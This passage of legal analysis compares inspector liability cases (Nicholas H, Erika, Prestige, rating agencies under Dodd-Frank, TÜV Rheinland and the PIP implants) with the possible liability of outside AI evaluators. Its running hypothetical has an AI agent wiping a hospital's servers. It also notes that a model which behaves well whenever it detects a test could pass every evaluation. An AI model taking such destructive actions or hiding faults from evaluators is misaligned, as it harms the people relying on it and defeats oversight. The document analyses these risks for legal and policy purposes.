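In 1986, the cargo ship *Nicholas H* developed cracks in its hull and anchored off Puerto Rico. A surveyor from the Japanese society NKK first called for permanent repairs, then let the ship sail with temporary ones. It sank within days with about $6 million of cargo. The cargo's owners recovered $500,000 from the shipowner, whose liability was limited by law, and sued NKK for the rest.

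In 1995, the House of Lords ruled that NKK owed the cargo owners no duty, even assuming that the surveyor had been careless and that the loss counted as physical damage. Lord Steyn gave several reasons. International rules already divided the risk between shipowners and cargo owners, and a claim against NKK would upset that division. Classification societies would have to insure a risk that shipowners and cargo owners had already insured. NKK worked for the safety of everyone at sea and did not seek a profit. The threat of lawsuits might make societies reluctant to inspect the ships that most needed it. The cargo owners had also not relied on the survey. Lord Lloyd dissented because the surveyor had been directly involved in sending a damaged ship to sea.

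The reason based on international rules doesn't apply to AI, because no treaty divides losses between developers and hospitals. The argument about public purpose might help METR but would be harder for Accenture to make. The *Nicholas H* ruling also may not protect an inspector from a claim like P's. In *Perrett v. Collins* (1998), an English appeals court held that an inspector who certified a home-built aircraft as fit to fly owed a duty of care to a passenger injured when it crashed. The court distinguished the *Nicholas H* because the passenger had suffered bodily injury.

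French courts did hold a classification society liable after the tanker *Erika* broke up off Brittany in December 1999 and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. The Italian society RINA had renewed the ship's certificate. In 2008, a Paris criminal court convicted RINA of negligently causing pollution, finding that it had acted in haste and under commercial pressure despite signs of corrosion. France's highest court upheld the conviction in 2012 and left RINA liable, together with others, for about €200 million in damages to the French state, local authorities and other victims. RINA had argued that it was inspecting on behalf of Malta and shared that state's immunity, but the court held that it had given up this argument by taking part in the case for years. An international convention on oil pollution protects some businesses that work on ships unless they are reckless. The court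 found RINA reckless, so the case is weak authority for making an inspector pay for ordinary carelessness.

Spain lost a lawsuit in the United States over a similar disaster, the breakup of the tanker *Prestige* off Galicia in November 2002. It had sued the American Bureau of Shipping, which had certified the ship, for about $1 billion. A federal judge in New York ruled in 2010 that the bureau owed no duty to a coastal state, partly because the duty to keep a ship seaworthy belongs to its owner. In 2012, an appeals court upheld the result on the narrower ground that, even if the bureau had a duty not to be reckless, Spain lacked the evidence to prove that it had been.

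The same appeals court had already protected the bureau from one of its own clients. In *Sundance Cruises v. American Bureau of Shipping* (1993), the owner of a cruise ship that had sunk after hitting a rock sought $264 million from the bureau, which had charged $85,000. The court thought a claim more than 3,000 times the fee was strong evidence that neither side had meant the bureau to insure the ship. E would certainly cite the case, since H is claiming 600 times E's fee, but H never agreed to that fee or had any say in it.

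### Is a wiped server physical damage?

P has suffered an injury, so P can use the more generous rules. H's position depends on how a court classifies its $1.2 billion loss. Sections 311 and 324A cover damage to property as well as people, and H would say that M damaged its computer systems. E would reply that the machines still work and only data was lost, so H's loss is financial.

American courts have disagreed in insurance disputes about whether the loss of data or software counts as property damage. In *American Guarantee v. Ingram Micro* (2000), a federal judge in Arizona held that computers had suffered physical damage when a power cut erased their programming. In *America Online v. St. Paul Mercury* (2003), a federal appeals court held that data and software are not tangible property. Both courts were interpreting insurance policies, so their rulings do not bind a court deciding what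 E owes H. If M had also burned out cooling pumps or ruined refrigerated medicines, H could clearly claim for those.

If the court treats the loss as financial, H has to satisfy section 552 or its local equivalent. H probably would if D had told E that it would show the report to hospitals choosing a model, but probably would not if E had written a general assessment that D later put on its website. In New York, H would also need some dealings with E, such as a briefing at which E's staff discussed how H planned to use M. In each case, the transaction matters as well as the reader. If E knew that hospitals would use M to draft letters, E could argue that giving M control of H's servers was a different transaction with a far larger risk.

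A legal requirement to provide information could widen an evaluator's duty of care considerably. Section 552, which Syfert quotes in full, has an exception for anyone under a "public duty" to provide information. Such a person is liable to the whole class that the public duty is meant to benefit, in any transaction in which it is meant to protect them. If a state required E, as an independent verification organisation, to certify models in order to protect hospitals, H would belong to that class even if E had never heard of H.

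### Disclaimers and liability caps

E will probably print a warning on its report, like "for D's use only; no third party may rely on this". In *Hedley Byrne*, the words "without responsibility" were enough to defeat the claim. In a section 552 case, a clear warning also helps show that E did not mean to inform H and that H's reliance was unreasonable.

S&P also had disclaimers, which stated that investors should not use ratings to make investment decisions. According to De Bruyne, the Australian courts found this inconsistent with the reason issuers paid for ratings, and thought that a disclaimer of all care would make a rating "futile and self-defeating". S&P could legitimately warn that it was not advising anyone to buy, because it did not know each investor's circumstances. But a disclaimer meant to exclude liability had to be much more prominent. Jagot also refused to reduce the councils'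 damages for any carelessness of their own.

A court could reconcile these cases by asking what, if anything, the maker of the statement was paid for. Easipower's bankers answered an inquiry as a favour. If D paid E $2 million for a report to show to customers, a sentence telling customers not to rely on it would contradict that purpose. A court is more likely to uphold a narrower warning, such as "We did not test M with control of servers, and this report should not be used to decide whether to give it such control." This warning gives H information it can act on and leaves E responsible for the tests it did run.

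Disclaimers do little to protect an evaluator from claims by someone who never saw the report. In *Hanberry*, Hearst pointed out that its seal promised only a replacement or refund. The court held that this wording could limit what Hearst owed under a contract, but not what it owed for carelessly causing an injury.

A cap in E's contract with D also doesn't normally bind outsiders. Suppose the contract limits E's liability to its $2 million fee. D has agreed to that limit, but H and P have not. E could make H sign a letter accepting the cap before sending it the report, as accountants often do when a client wants to share their work. E could also have D promise to cover any claims by outsiders. That promise, called an indemnity, would protect E much more than a disclaimer would, as long as D stayed solvent.

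### Would a better test have caught the fault?

H must also show that it would probably have avoided the loss if E had been careful. This was fairly easy in the Australian case, because experts could put the right volatility into the model and see that the notes missed the AAA threshold, and the AAA rating had been decisive for every council. The financial crisis did not excuse S&P, because the notes had always been vulnerable to the kind of market in which they failed.

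An AI model behaves less predictably, so an extra test might have found nothing. Suppose that E planned 50 tests, carelessly skipped 25, and saw no deletions in the rest, and that M had a 2% chance of deleting files in each test, independently of the others. The chance that the 25 skipped tests would have caught at least one deletion is 1 − 0.98²⁵, or about 40%. Civil courts usually ask whether something is more likely than not, so H would lose even though E was careless. H would win on this point if the probability per test were above about 2.7%. At 5%, for example, the skipped tests would have had about a 72% chance of catching a deletion.

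H might overcome this by rerunning the skipped tests on the same version of M, if D has kept it. But D controls the model, and a different result today would not prove what E would have seen then. Evaluation awareness also makes H's task harder, because a model that behaves well whenever it detects signs of a test could have passed all 50.

H must also show that, had E caught the fault, E would have reported it and H would then have rejected M or kept it away from the servers. D might also have fixed the fault before release, which would have protected H too. But if H had already signed its contract with D and did not open the report until after the failure, E's carelessness made no difference to H. An internal memo that made a favourable report a condition of deployment would be very strong evidence for H.

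P must also prove that wiping the systems caused the injury. If a nurse gave the wrong dose because M had deleted P's records, causation is clear. If P's condition would have worsened anyway, E has a good defence.

### Dividing the loss with D

Even if H proves everything, a court would probably blame D more than E, since D built and sold M. Some American states make each defendant pay only its own share. Others let the claimant collect the whole sum from any defendant, which must then try to recover the other defendants' shares from them. If a court assigned E 10% of the blame, its share of H's loss would be $120 million, or 60 times its fee. Under the second approach, E could owe all $1.2 billion if D went bankrupt. H might also bear a substantial share of the blame if it gave M control of its servers without backups.

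Jagot split the councils' loss equally between S&P, ABN Amro and the dealer, but the appeal judges allowed one challenge to the split, according to Mondaq's *Full Federal Court upholds landmark judgment*. The relevant statute permits a split only for claims based on misleading conduct alone, according to the Federal Court's summary, and the councils had also proved that S&P published false statements. Jones Day reports that the one-third share still applied to the negligence claim, but InvestorDaily's *Federal Court rejects S&P appeal* (2014) described all three defendants as "100 per cent liable" for the councils' losses.

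S&P owed this money even though ABN Amro had given it the wrong volatility figure, because S&P could easily have checked the figure. Evaluators often have to use developers' figures, as METR did when it relied on benchmark scores from Anthropic. If D tells E that M deleted no files in a million internal runs, and E has the logs but never opens them, E is in much the same position as S&P. If D refuses to hand over the logs and E says so in the report, E has probably taken reasonable care, and H's claim is against D.

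## What the Dodd-Frank Act changed for rating agencies

Congress can settle by statute some of the questions the courts left open about the rating agencies. In July 2010, as part of the Dodd-Frank financial reforms, it passed a provision close to Volokh's idea of official reports by firms that agree to be liable for negligence. The agencies avoided it within days by refusing to let bond issuers name them.

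### Can the government make an assessor register?

Rating agencies could choose whether to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator. Before Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, the Obama administration proposed to make registration compulsory, and the Treasury asked the Justice Department whether the First Amendment allowed this.

In the Department of Justice's *Mandatory Registration of Credit Rating Agencies* (2009), David Barron, the acting head of its Office of Legal Counsel, concluded that the proposed registration requirement was compatible with the First Amendment because it exempted some publishers. An agency would not have to register if issuers did not pay it and it published its ratings only in a genuine newspaper, magazine or financial publication. The exemption mattered because the Supreme Court had said in *Thomas v. Collins*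 (1945) that requiring people to register before making a public speech is generally incompatible with free speech.

Barron took the distinction between publishers and professionals from *Lowe v. SEC* (1985). The SEC had revoked Lowe's registration as an investment adviser after his conviction for financial crimes, and then tried to stop him publishing an investment newsletter. The Supreme Court ruled for Lowe because the newsletter gave every subscriber the same impersonal advice. In a separate opinion, Justice White contrasted this kind of publishing with the work of a professional who "takes the affairs of a client personally in hand". The government may license such professionals, including lawyers, even though much of their work is speech.

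An agency that an issuer pays is a bit like both, since it serves a client and publishes its rating to everyone. Barron thought the client mattered more. According to the Treasury, issuers ordinarily saw a rating before publication and could discuss it with the agency. Barron also cited an Oklahoma appeals court, which in 2004 let an issuer sue agencies for negligent misrepresentation because they had given their opinions "as professionals being paid". That decision is hard to reconcile with the *Compuware* ruling three years later. A footnote lists a 2005 decision in the agencies' favour, in which a federal judge in Texas held that the First Amendment barred a negligent misrepresentation claim over Enron's ratings because the agencies had distributed them "to the world".

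On Barron's reasoning, a state could require E to hold a licence, since D hired it to test M. Transluce, which takes no payment from OpenAI and publishes its findings, could more plausibly compare itself to Lowe. But the opinion gives only limited support to AI licensing laws. Barron took no view on the particular rules for registered agencies and did not discuss whether investors could claim damages for a careless rating. The opinion does not bind courts, and the Supreme Court weakened part of its reasoning in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), when it declined to treat professional speech as a separate category with less protection, although it allowed states to regulate professional conduct that involves speech. Congress ultimately left registration voluntary.

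### "Fundamentally commercial in character"

Section 931 of the Act, which the U.S. Code prints as a note, contains Congress's findings about rating agencies. In 2006, Congress described what the agencies produce as "ratings, publications, writings, analyses, and reports", which made the agencies sound like publishers. In 2010, it found that their activities were "fundamentally commercial in character" and concluded that they should face the same standards of liability as auditors and securities analysts.

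The Dodd-Frank findings do not mention the First Amendment, and Congress cannot shrink a constitutional right by relabelling the speech. Guo's *Credit Rating Agency Reform* therefore goes too far when it infers that the First Amendment no longer protects ratings. In a passage Carr quotes from *Citizens United* (2010), the Supreme Court said that courts should defer to Congress's finding that a problem exists, but that the remedy must still comply with the First Amendment.

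A judge who already regarded ratings as commercial speech could cite section 931 in support. But the agencies could cite it too, because Congress also found that their activities are "matters of national public interest", which closely resembles the public concern on which the actual malice rule depends. A legislature that stresses the public importance of AI evaluators' work in similar findings could strengthen the defence it wants to weaken.

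### What investors had to plead

Section 933 applied the enforcement and penalty provisions of the Securities Exchange Act to rating agencies' statements in the same way that they apply to statements by accounting firms and securities analysts. It also removed a provision in a 2006 law that let agencies keep all their existing defences when they registered.

Section 933 also denied the agencies the safe harbour for forward-looking statements, which protects a company's forecast if it comes with meaningful warnings or if the plaintiff cannot prove that the speaker knew it was false. Without section 933, an agency could have argued that this protection covers ratings because they forecast whether a borrower will repay. An agency can still argue that the First Amendment protects ratings for the same reason.

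The most promising change was to what investors must plead about an agency's state of mind. In 1995, Congress had required investors suing for securities fraud to state specific facts that create a "strong inference" of intent or recklessness. In *Tellabs* (2007), the Supreme Court held that this inference must be at least as compelling as any innocent explanation. Investors also can't demand the defendant's documents while a judge decides whether to dismiss the case.

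Guo describes how these rules worked against Lloyds Bank, which had sued Moody's over notes issued by National Century, a finance company. In 2008, a federal judge in Ohio rejected Moody's First Amendment defence, but he also found that Lloyds had not pleaded enough about Moody's state of mind. He suggested that the bank should have identified the documents that alerted Moody's to the problems, which it could hardly have done without access to Moody's files.

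Under section 933, investors can instead plead facts strongly suggesting that the agency knowingly or recklessly failed either to reasonably investigate the facts its rating relied on or to obtain reasonable verification of them from sources independent of the issuer and the underwriter (the bank selling the securities). They need not show that the agency doubted its own rating. If the same rule applied to AI evaluators, H would not need an email in which E's staff called M unsafe. It could plead that E had accepted D's claim of a million clean internal runs while knowing that nobody had opened the logs.

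However, an agency that is merely careless is still not liable under the new test, because the failure must be at least reckless. The test also covers only claims under the Exchange Act, so it would not have helped CalPERS with its negligence claim under state law. The ban on early demands for documents still applies until an investor has survived a motion to dismiss, so the investor must find out how an agency checked its facts without seeing its files. Guo writes that section 933 in effect ended the ban, but if it had, Guo's own later proposal to allow limited demands before the motion is decided would be unnecessary.

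Investors hardly used the new test. In 2016, Guo knew of no complaint that relied on it. An Illinois bank mentioned the duty to verify in a 2013 complaint against the agencies, but a judge dismissed its case in 2015. Guo explains that the Supreme Court had narrowed securities fraud claims in general, so investors turned to state law, and that most claims left over from the crisis were too old to bring. Guo adds that the new test may even have been harder to meet in New York's federal courts than the old one, which an investor could satisfy by showing that an agency had failed to check information it had a duty to monitor.

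The agencies had also added promises of reasonable investigation to their codes of conduct, and Fitch's closely followed the wording of the Act. Guo thinks such promises make it harder for an investor without inside information to plead that an agency failed to investigate. This seems legally doubtful, since a promise to investigate is not evidence that anyone did. But an evaluator could easily copy the tactic by writing "E takes reasonable steps to verify developers' data" at the front of every report, and H would still need to discover which steps E took.

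### Removing ratings from federal rules

Congress also tried to make credit ratings matter less. Before 2010, many federal rules required financial institutions to consult them. Mollengarden's *Credit Ratings, Congress, and Mandatory Self Reliance* explains that section 939A required federal agencies to identify every reference to credit ratings in their regulations and replace it. If a rule about which bonds a bank may hold no longer mentions ratings, a rating agency's mistake or refusal to give a rating does less damage.

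Removing the reliance on ratings from federal rules was a sensible companion to stricter liability, but Congress got the order wrong. Federal agencies needed time to rewrite their rules, but the most demanding of the new liability provisions took effect the day after President Obama signed the Act. One SEC rule then still required some issuers to disclose their ratings.

### The repeal of Rule 436(g)

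That provision was section 939G. The University of Cincinnati College of Law's *Section 939G* reproduces its single sentence, under which Rule 436(g) "shall have no force or effect".

A company must usually file a registration statement with the SEC, describing itself and the securities, before it can sell them to the public. Omnicare's investors sued over such a document under section 11 of the Securities Act. Section 11 also makes an expert who agreed to be named in the document, such as an auditor, liable for false or misleading statements in the part that the expert prepared or certified. To avoid liability, the expert must prove that it investigated reasonably and reasonably believed its statements were true, while the investor does not have to prove that the expert was careless.

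Davis Polk's *Guidance on Use of Credit Ratings in Securities Offerings Following Dodd-Frank* explains that under Rule 436 an issuer needs an expert's consent before including the expert's work. Paragraph (g) made an exception for ratings from registered agencies, so an issuer could include an "AAA" rating in its registration statement without the agency facing liability as an expert. After Dodd-Frank repealed this exception, the issuer had to obtain and file the agency's consent. According to the law firm Chapman and Cutler, that consent exposed the agency to liability under section 11.

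This put agencies in much the same position as auditors, as Congress had said it wanted. It did not require them to guarantee that borrowers would repay. Under *Omnicare*, a sincere rating with a proper basis is not false merely because the bond later defaults, and an agency that had investigated reasonably would also have a defence. But the Supreme Court did not decide *Omnicare* until 2015, so in 2010 the agencies were understandably alarmed by a new liability of uncertain scope, with damages that could reach the full price of the securities.

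### A $1.08 billion sale without a printed rating

Obama signed the Act on 21 July 2010. The next day, Romanek (2010) reported in *Dodd-Frank Signed* that all the rating agencies were refusing consent for the time being. According to American Banker's *Ford Motor Credit in $1B Bond Sale*, the agencies had forbidden clients to include their ratings in offering documents, arguing that the new law exposed them to unknown liability if an issuer defaulted.

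The rating agencies' refusal to consent to the use of their ratings blocked public sales of new asset-backed securities, bonds repaid from a pool of loans such as car loans. If a sale of these bonds depended on a rating, SEC rules required the issuer to disclose the minimum grade and name the agency. According to Romanek, every public sale depended on one. Without consent, an issuer would break one rule by including the rating and another by leaving it out. It could still sell privately to large institutions, but those buyers would have no section 11 claim against anyone.

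Ford Motor Credit, the carmaker's lending arm, was about to sell $1.08 billion of bonds backed by car loans. According to Asset Securitization Report's *Ford Pushes Through with Offering Despite Problems in ABS Market*, Ford reportedly pulled the sale on the Wednesday, after S&P, Moody's, Fitch and the smaller agency DBRS withdrew their ratings from public offering documents. Another issuer reportedly pulled a sale too.

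Late on Thursday, the SEC's staff sent Ford a no-action letter, which is a promise not to recommend enforcement over a particular course of conduct. The letter allowed Ford and other issuers of asset-backed securities to omit the ratings disclosure for six months, and Ford went ahead with its sale. Issuers of ordinary corporate bonds were less affected, because no similar rule required them to disclose ratings. The law firm Paul, Weiss advised that issuers could still mention ratings without consent for certain limited purposes.

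The relief was due to end in January 2011, but on 23 November 2010 the SEC (2010) extended it "pending further notice". The staff understood that the agencies still refused to consent, and feared that without the extension nobody could sell asset-backed securities publicly. The staff also cited market uncertainty and the time needed to complete other reforms under the Act.

The agencies gave up very little. Ford's sale could still depend on their ratings, and they could still charge for them. The only change was that the registration statement no longer mentioned the ratings, which removed the agencies' section 11 liability.

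### Sixteen years of temporary relief

Critics attacked the arrangement from both sides. Massachusetts published a letter that raised the two Ford letters with the SEC and welcomed the "duty of competence" the state believed the Act had imposed on agencies. Some members of Congress wanted to abolish the new liability. Orrick reported that a House committee approved a bill in July 2011 to repeal section 939G, but the bill never became law.

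In January 2022, ten organisations and individuals, including the law professor Frank Partnoy, asked the SEC to withdraw the relief. Their letter, which Americans for Financial Reform (2022) published, argues that the SEC's staff had contravened the "unambiguous language" of section 939G. Strictly, the staff had not, because they waived one of the SEC's own disclosure rules and left Rule 436(g) repealed, so an agency that consented would still be liable as an expert. But the signatories were right about the effect. Congress's plan worked only if ratings appeared in registration statements, and the staff had removed the main reason for asset-backed issuers to include them.

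The original justification for the relief has also weakened. In 2014 the SEC adopted major rules for rating agencies and revised its disclosure rules for asset-backed securities, but it left the relief in place.

It still appears to be in effect in December 2026. There is no sign that the SEC has withdrawn it, but no recent SEC statement confirms that it remains in force. The SEC's current priority is to bring more issuers into the public market. In a consultation in the Federal Register (2025), it asked about easing the disclosure of mortgage data and changing the definition of an asset-backed security. Inside Mortgage Finance reported in July 2026 that the SEC was working on a proposal to encourage public sales. The SEC is therefore unlikely to revive a requirement that once stopped such sales.

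### Could AI evaluators refuse too?

Suppose a state forbids D to release a model until D files a report by a named outside evaluator. The evaluator must consent to being named and is then liable for careless mistakes. E's fee would be $2 million. If E thinks the chance of having to pay H's full loss of $1.2 billion is more than 1 in 600, its expected liability exceeds its fee, so it refuses consent. If every other qualified evaluator also refuses, D cannot release M. D warns the state that its competitors will overtake it, and the regulator waives the filing requirement. E then posts its report on its own website, and H relies on it as before.

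No evaluator has that power today, because the White House accord is voluntary. A developer that could not find a willing auditor by 31 December would break a promise, but it could still release its models. The danger would arise if a law made evaluation a condition of release.

Few evaluators would be available when such a law took effect. OpenAI named only four assessors for its embedded programme, and one of them, METR, also works inside Anthropic. Still, the supply could grow faster than it did for ratings. Large consultancies and accounting firms already sell work they can be sued over, and a government body such as CAISI could test a model if no private evaluator would. But a firm that accepts liability may know little about subjects such as scheming, and federal law would probably bar H from suing over a CAISI report.

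A state could also create its own bottleneck by licensing too few evaluators. Egan-Jones, a small rating agency, has sought SEC approval to rate asset-backed securities on and off since 2013, and Inside Mortgage Finance reported that the SEC rejected its latest application in August 2026. The SEC may have had good reasons, but each rejection makes a refusal by the approved firms more powerful, because issuers have one fewer alternative.

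Many AI evaluators have much less money to lose than the rating agencies. A nonprofit with $5 million can't pay more than that, however large the judgment against it. It might therefore consent to a liability that would have deterred Moody's, and a plaintiff who won would recover almost nothing. Compulsory insurance would fix this, but insurers could then refuse to cover evaluators.

The pressure on the regulator would differ too. In 2010, the SEC's staff were worried about a fragile credit market two years after a financial crisis. A regulator might tolerate a delay to a new model, which would hurt mainly D, but would find it much harder to block an update that fixed a dangerous fault in a model hospitals were already using. A law could let urgent repairs go ahead before the evaluation.

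The main flaw in Congress's design was that an agency could avoid liability without giving up any business. A legislature could instead impose the duty of care on anyone paid to evaluate certain models, wherever the report appears. The EU took a similar approach when it gave investors a direct claim against rating agencies. E could then escape the duty only by giving up its $2 million fee. A duty based on payment also fits Barron's reasoning better than one triggered by publication, because it regulates a service to a paying client and doesn't apply to unpaid critics.

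A state could also delay the requirement until several insured evaluators have agreed to do the work, and could give any waiver an expiry date that only the legislature may extend. But however the law is drafted, a private evaluator can refuse to risk a $1.2 billion loss for $2 million. If nobody will do the work on those terms, the state must limit the liability, require developers to pay more, or do the testing itself.

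## Certification bodies under European Union law

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, will require an outside certifier to assess some AI systems before sale from December 2027. The Act follows the method of EU product-safety law, in which legislation sets broad requirements, technical standards fill in the details, and a procedure called conformity assessment shows that a product meets them. In some cases the manufacturer can carry out this procedure alone, but in others it needs a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to do the checking.

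French and German courts have spent more than a decade deciding what the German notified body TÜV Rheinland owes women who received faulty breast implants. Their rulings are the best guide to what E might owe H and P in Europe.

### Who checks a high-risk system

The Act calls a company that puts an AI system on the market under its own name a provider, and it places the heaviest duties on providers of high-risk systems. There are two groups of high-risk systems. The first group consists of products that EU safety law already covered, such as medical devices and toys. If the older rules require a notified body to assess the product, that body also checks whether it meets the AI requirements. The second group consists of systems for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including recruitment, credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients.

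Providers check nearly all Annex III systems themselves. Under the procedure reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the provider verifies its own quality management system, meaning its procedures for designing, testing and monitoring products. It also examines the AI system's technical documentation and checks that the development process matched it. It then signs a declaration, attaches the CE mark that EU law requires, and can start selling.

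Biometric systems, such as facial recognition, are the exception. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43 Conformity Assessment* explains that providers who have fully applied the EU's harmonised standards, or the substitute specifications that the European Commission can issue, may either assess their systems themselves or use a notified body. Other providers need a notified body. According to activeMind.legal, a public regulator takes the notified body's place if the customer is a police, immigration or asylum authority.

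EU lawmakers originally wanted notified bodies to do much more, but Langenbucher explains that they did not want to rush member states into setting up enough of these bodies. The Commission can still extend the requirement for notified-body assessment to other Annex III uses.

| System | Who checks it before sale | When the duties start |
|---|---|---|
| AI in a medical device | A notified body, if the rules on medical devices require one | 2 August 2028 |
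| Biometric system | The provider, if it has fully applied the standards; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Recruitment, credit scoring or emergency triage | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| General-purpose model | Its developer, under separate rules | August 2025 for new models |

An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties, which had been due to start in August 2026 and August 2027. It also amended Article 43, which sets the rules on who needs a notified body. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, the text there does not yet include the changes.

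A general-purpose agent like M that controls a hospital's servers would probably fall outside both high-risk groups. If D sold M for triaging emergency patients, D would have to check it but could do so without a notified body, unless M also counted as a medical device. If H decided on its own to use M for triage, H might itself become the provider. The $1.2 billion failure could therefore happen in Europe without any notified body having had a reason to examine M.

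### From application to suspended certificate

If D instead sold a facial recognition system and needed a notified body, it could choose E. The European Commission's *Annex VII* divides E's work into examining D's quality management system, examining the technical documentation, and later checking that D follows the approved quality management system. E can ask for training and test data, demand more tests, or run its own. E can see the model's parameters only if all other reasonable means have failed. A certificate for an Annex III system lasts at most four years, and a substantial change to the system requires a new assessment.

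Article 31 of the EU AI Act requires a certification body to be independent of the system's developer, the developer's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. The body's staff cannot have helped to design or market the system, and the body cannot sell consultancy that would compromise its judgement. It must also carry "appropriate" liability insurance, unless its member state takes on the liability. The Act sets no minimum amount. Langenbucher thinks this insurance is probably for claims by the developer, since the Act gives people harmed by the system no right to sue the certification body.

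If E finds that a certified system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, unless D fixes the problem by a deadline E sets. E must act proportionately, give reasons and inform the national authority, and D can appeal. Because E is legally required to act, it would have a better defence to a lawsuit by D than a critic who had volunteered the same finding.

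A member state can also withdraw E's designation. D's certificate may then stay valid for nine months if the authorities confirm that the system poses no risk and another notified body takes over responsibility for it.

### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

Notified bodies do not assess general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Commission's AI Office supervises this work, and the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

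The Act does not require these developers to hire outside evaluators. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, requires companies that sign its safety chapter to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for systemic risks, with adequate access, information and time. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, and Meta refused.

A signatory can skip the outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when its model is at least about as safe as one that has already been through the process. The second is when it searched early and could not find qualified evaluators, although it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. A collective refusal by evaluators, like the rating agencies' refusal after the Dodd-Frank Act, would therefore not stop D from releasing M.

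After release, signatories must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to their most capable versions. They promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against those evaluators for their findings or publications. Evaluators lose this protection if, for example, they deliberately disrupt the service or ignore the company's procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities. The company cannot normally delay publication for more than 30 business days. These terms are close to the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues asked developers to offer in 2024. They protect E only from D, because the Code does not cover claims by H or P.

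### The implants that TÜV Rheinland certified

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, made silicone breast implants. Before it could sell them in the EU, it needed a notified body to approve its quality system and design file, so it hired TÜV Rheinland. TÜV did not certify individual implants.

Verbruggen and van Leeuwen report in *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach* that PIP's managers decided around 2000 to save money by filling randomly chosen implants with a much cheaper industrial gel. They kept those purchases out of the company's books and forged invoices for medical gel. TÜV assessed PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, announced every visit, and never physically inspected an implant. *Le Quotidien du Médecin* reports 13 checks between October 1997 and January 2010, none of which found a breach of the rules.

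In late 2009, French regulators noticed that PIP's implants were rupturing unusually often. They inspected the factory in March 2010 and found a different gel from the one PIP had declared, as ANSM's *Situation Update on Checking Procedures* (2011) records. By then PIP had sold nearly a million of the faulty implants. Le Quotidien du Médecin gives an estimate of 400,000 victims, most of them in Latin America.

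A French appeals court sentenced PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison for aggravated fraud and for swindling TÜV. Citeline's *French Supreme Court Finalizes PIP Fraud Rulings And Executive Sentencings* reports that the final criminal ruling recognised TÜV as a victim. But PIP had gone bankrupt and the women could not recover their losses from it, so thousands of them sued TÜV.

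### The EU Court's ruling in *Schmitt*

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and had them removed after the scandal. She sought €40,000 from TÜV, arguing that it would have discovered the fraud if it had checked PIP's delivery notes and invoices. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU Court what the directive on medical devices had required TÜV to do.

The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read the manufacturer's business records (*Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*, 2017). But if it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The Court also held that notified bodies do this work to protect patients.

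The Court of Justice nevertheless found no right to compensation in the directive. As Verbruggen and van Leeuwen explain, Schmitt could not derive one from the rule that notified bodies must carry insurance. This suggests that the insurance requirement in Article 31 of the AI Act may not create such a right either. National law would decide whether TÜV had to pay, provided that it treated such claims no worse than similar domestic ones and did not make them practically impossible.

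Verbruggen and van Leeuwen call it artificial to recognise a duty to protect patients while denying patients a right to enforce it. They also note that an auditor that announces every visit is very unlikely to uncover a fraud like PIP's, so it may never see the evidence that would oblige it to investigate further. AI evaluators have a similar problem with evaluation awareness, when a model recognises that it is being tested.

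The EU responded to the PIP scandal by requiring notified bodies for medical devices to make unannounced visits. Annex VII of the AI Act requires periodic audits but does not say that any of them must be unannounced, which is a strange omission so soon after the scandal.

### Different outcomes in Germany and France

Schmitt lost her case in June 2017. Under German law, she could base a claim on a breach of the medical device rules only if those rules protected people like her. The EU Court had ruled that they did, but the German judges found that TÜV had not broken the rules. On the facts she had put forward, TÜV neither knew nor should have known about PIP's fraud before she received her implants. Langenbucher describes this outcome as exoneration, but also reports that a later ruling by the same court left open negligence and other tort claims against notified bodies, depending on the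 facts.

Claimants in France do not first have to show that a rule protects them. A commercial court in Toulon held TÜV liable in 2013, but an appeals court in Aix-en-Provence reversed that decision in 2015, reasoning that nobody could have expected TÜV to discover such a cunning fraud. France's highest court quashed the Aix ruling in 2018. According to Jones Day's *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies* (2019), the court relied on a statement by TÜV's subcontractor about what it had checked at PIP.

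The most damaging evidence against TÜV was that PIP's recorded purchases from its only authorised gel supplier were too small for the number of implants it made. In 2004 it bought no authorised gel. The Cour de cassation noted in one of its rulings that the auditors had acknowledged checking the purchasing department's accounts.

In February 2021, the Cour d'appel (2021) in Aix, now hearing a different group of claims, held that this mismatch called for unannounced visits and that such visits would necessarily have revealed how PIP hid its home-made gel. It was the first appeals court to hold TÜV liable. It admitted 13,456 claimants, rejected 6,205 and set a provisional award of €3,000 each, or about €40 million if every admitted claimant received it.

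After the highest court sent the case back, the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) also held TÜV liable in May 2021, but only for the period from September 2006, which excluded several hundred women. The Cour de cassation found this cut-off contradictory in *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), because the Paris court had itself noted the missing purchases in earlier years. It also faulted the auditors for playing down serious, recurring problems with sterilisation and complaint handling, and for growing closer to PIP over time.

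The same ruling allowed women outside the EU to claim compensation, because people there also trust the CE mark. Women whose implants had not visibly failed could claim for the anxiety of carrying an undeclared gel, and distributors could recover their losses.

Le Quotidien du Médecin reports that on the same day the judges quashed a Versailles ruling that had rejected claims by more than 200 women living in Sweden. They sent the unresolved parts of these cases to an appeals court in Lyon. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) lists two more rulings by France's highest court, from January and June 2024.

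The German and French courts probably disagreed more about the evidence than about EU law. The German judges relied on the facts as Schmitt had pleaded them, in which PIP had deceived everyone. The French judges had the purchasing figures, which TÜV's auditors could have compared with PIP's output.

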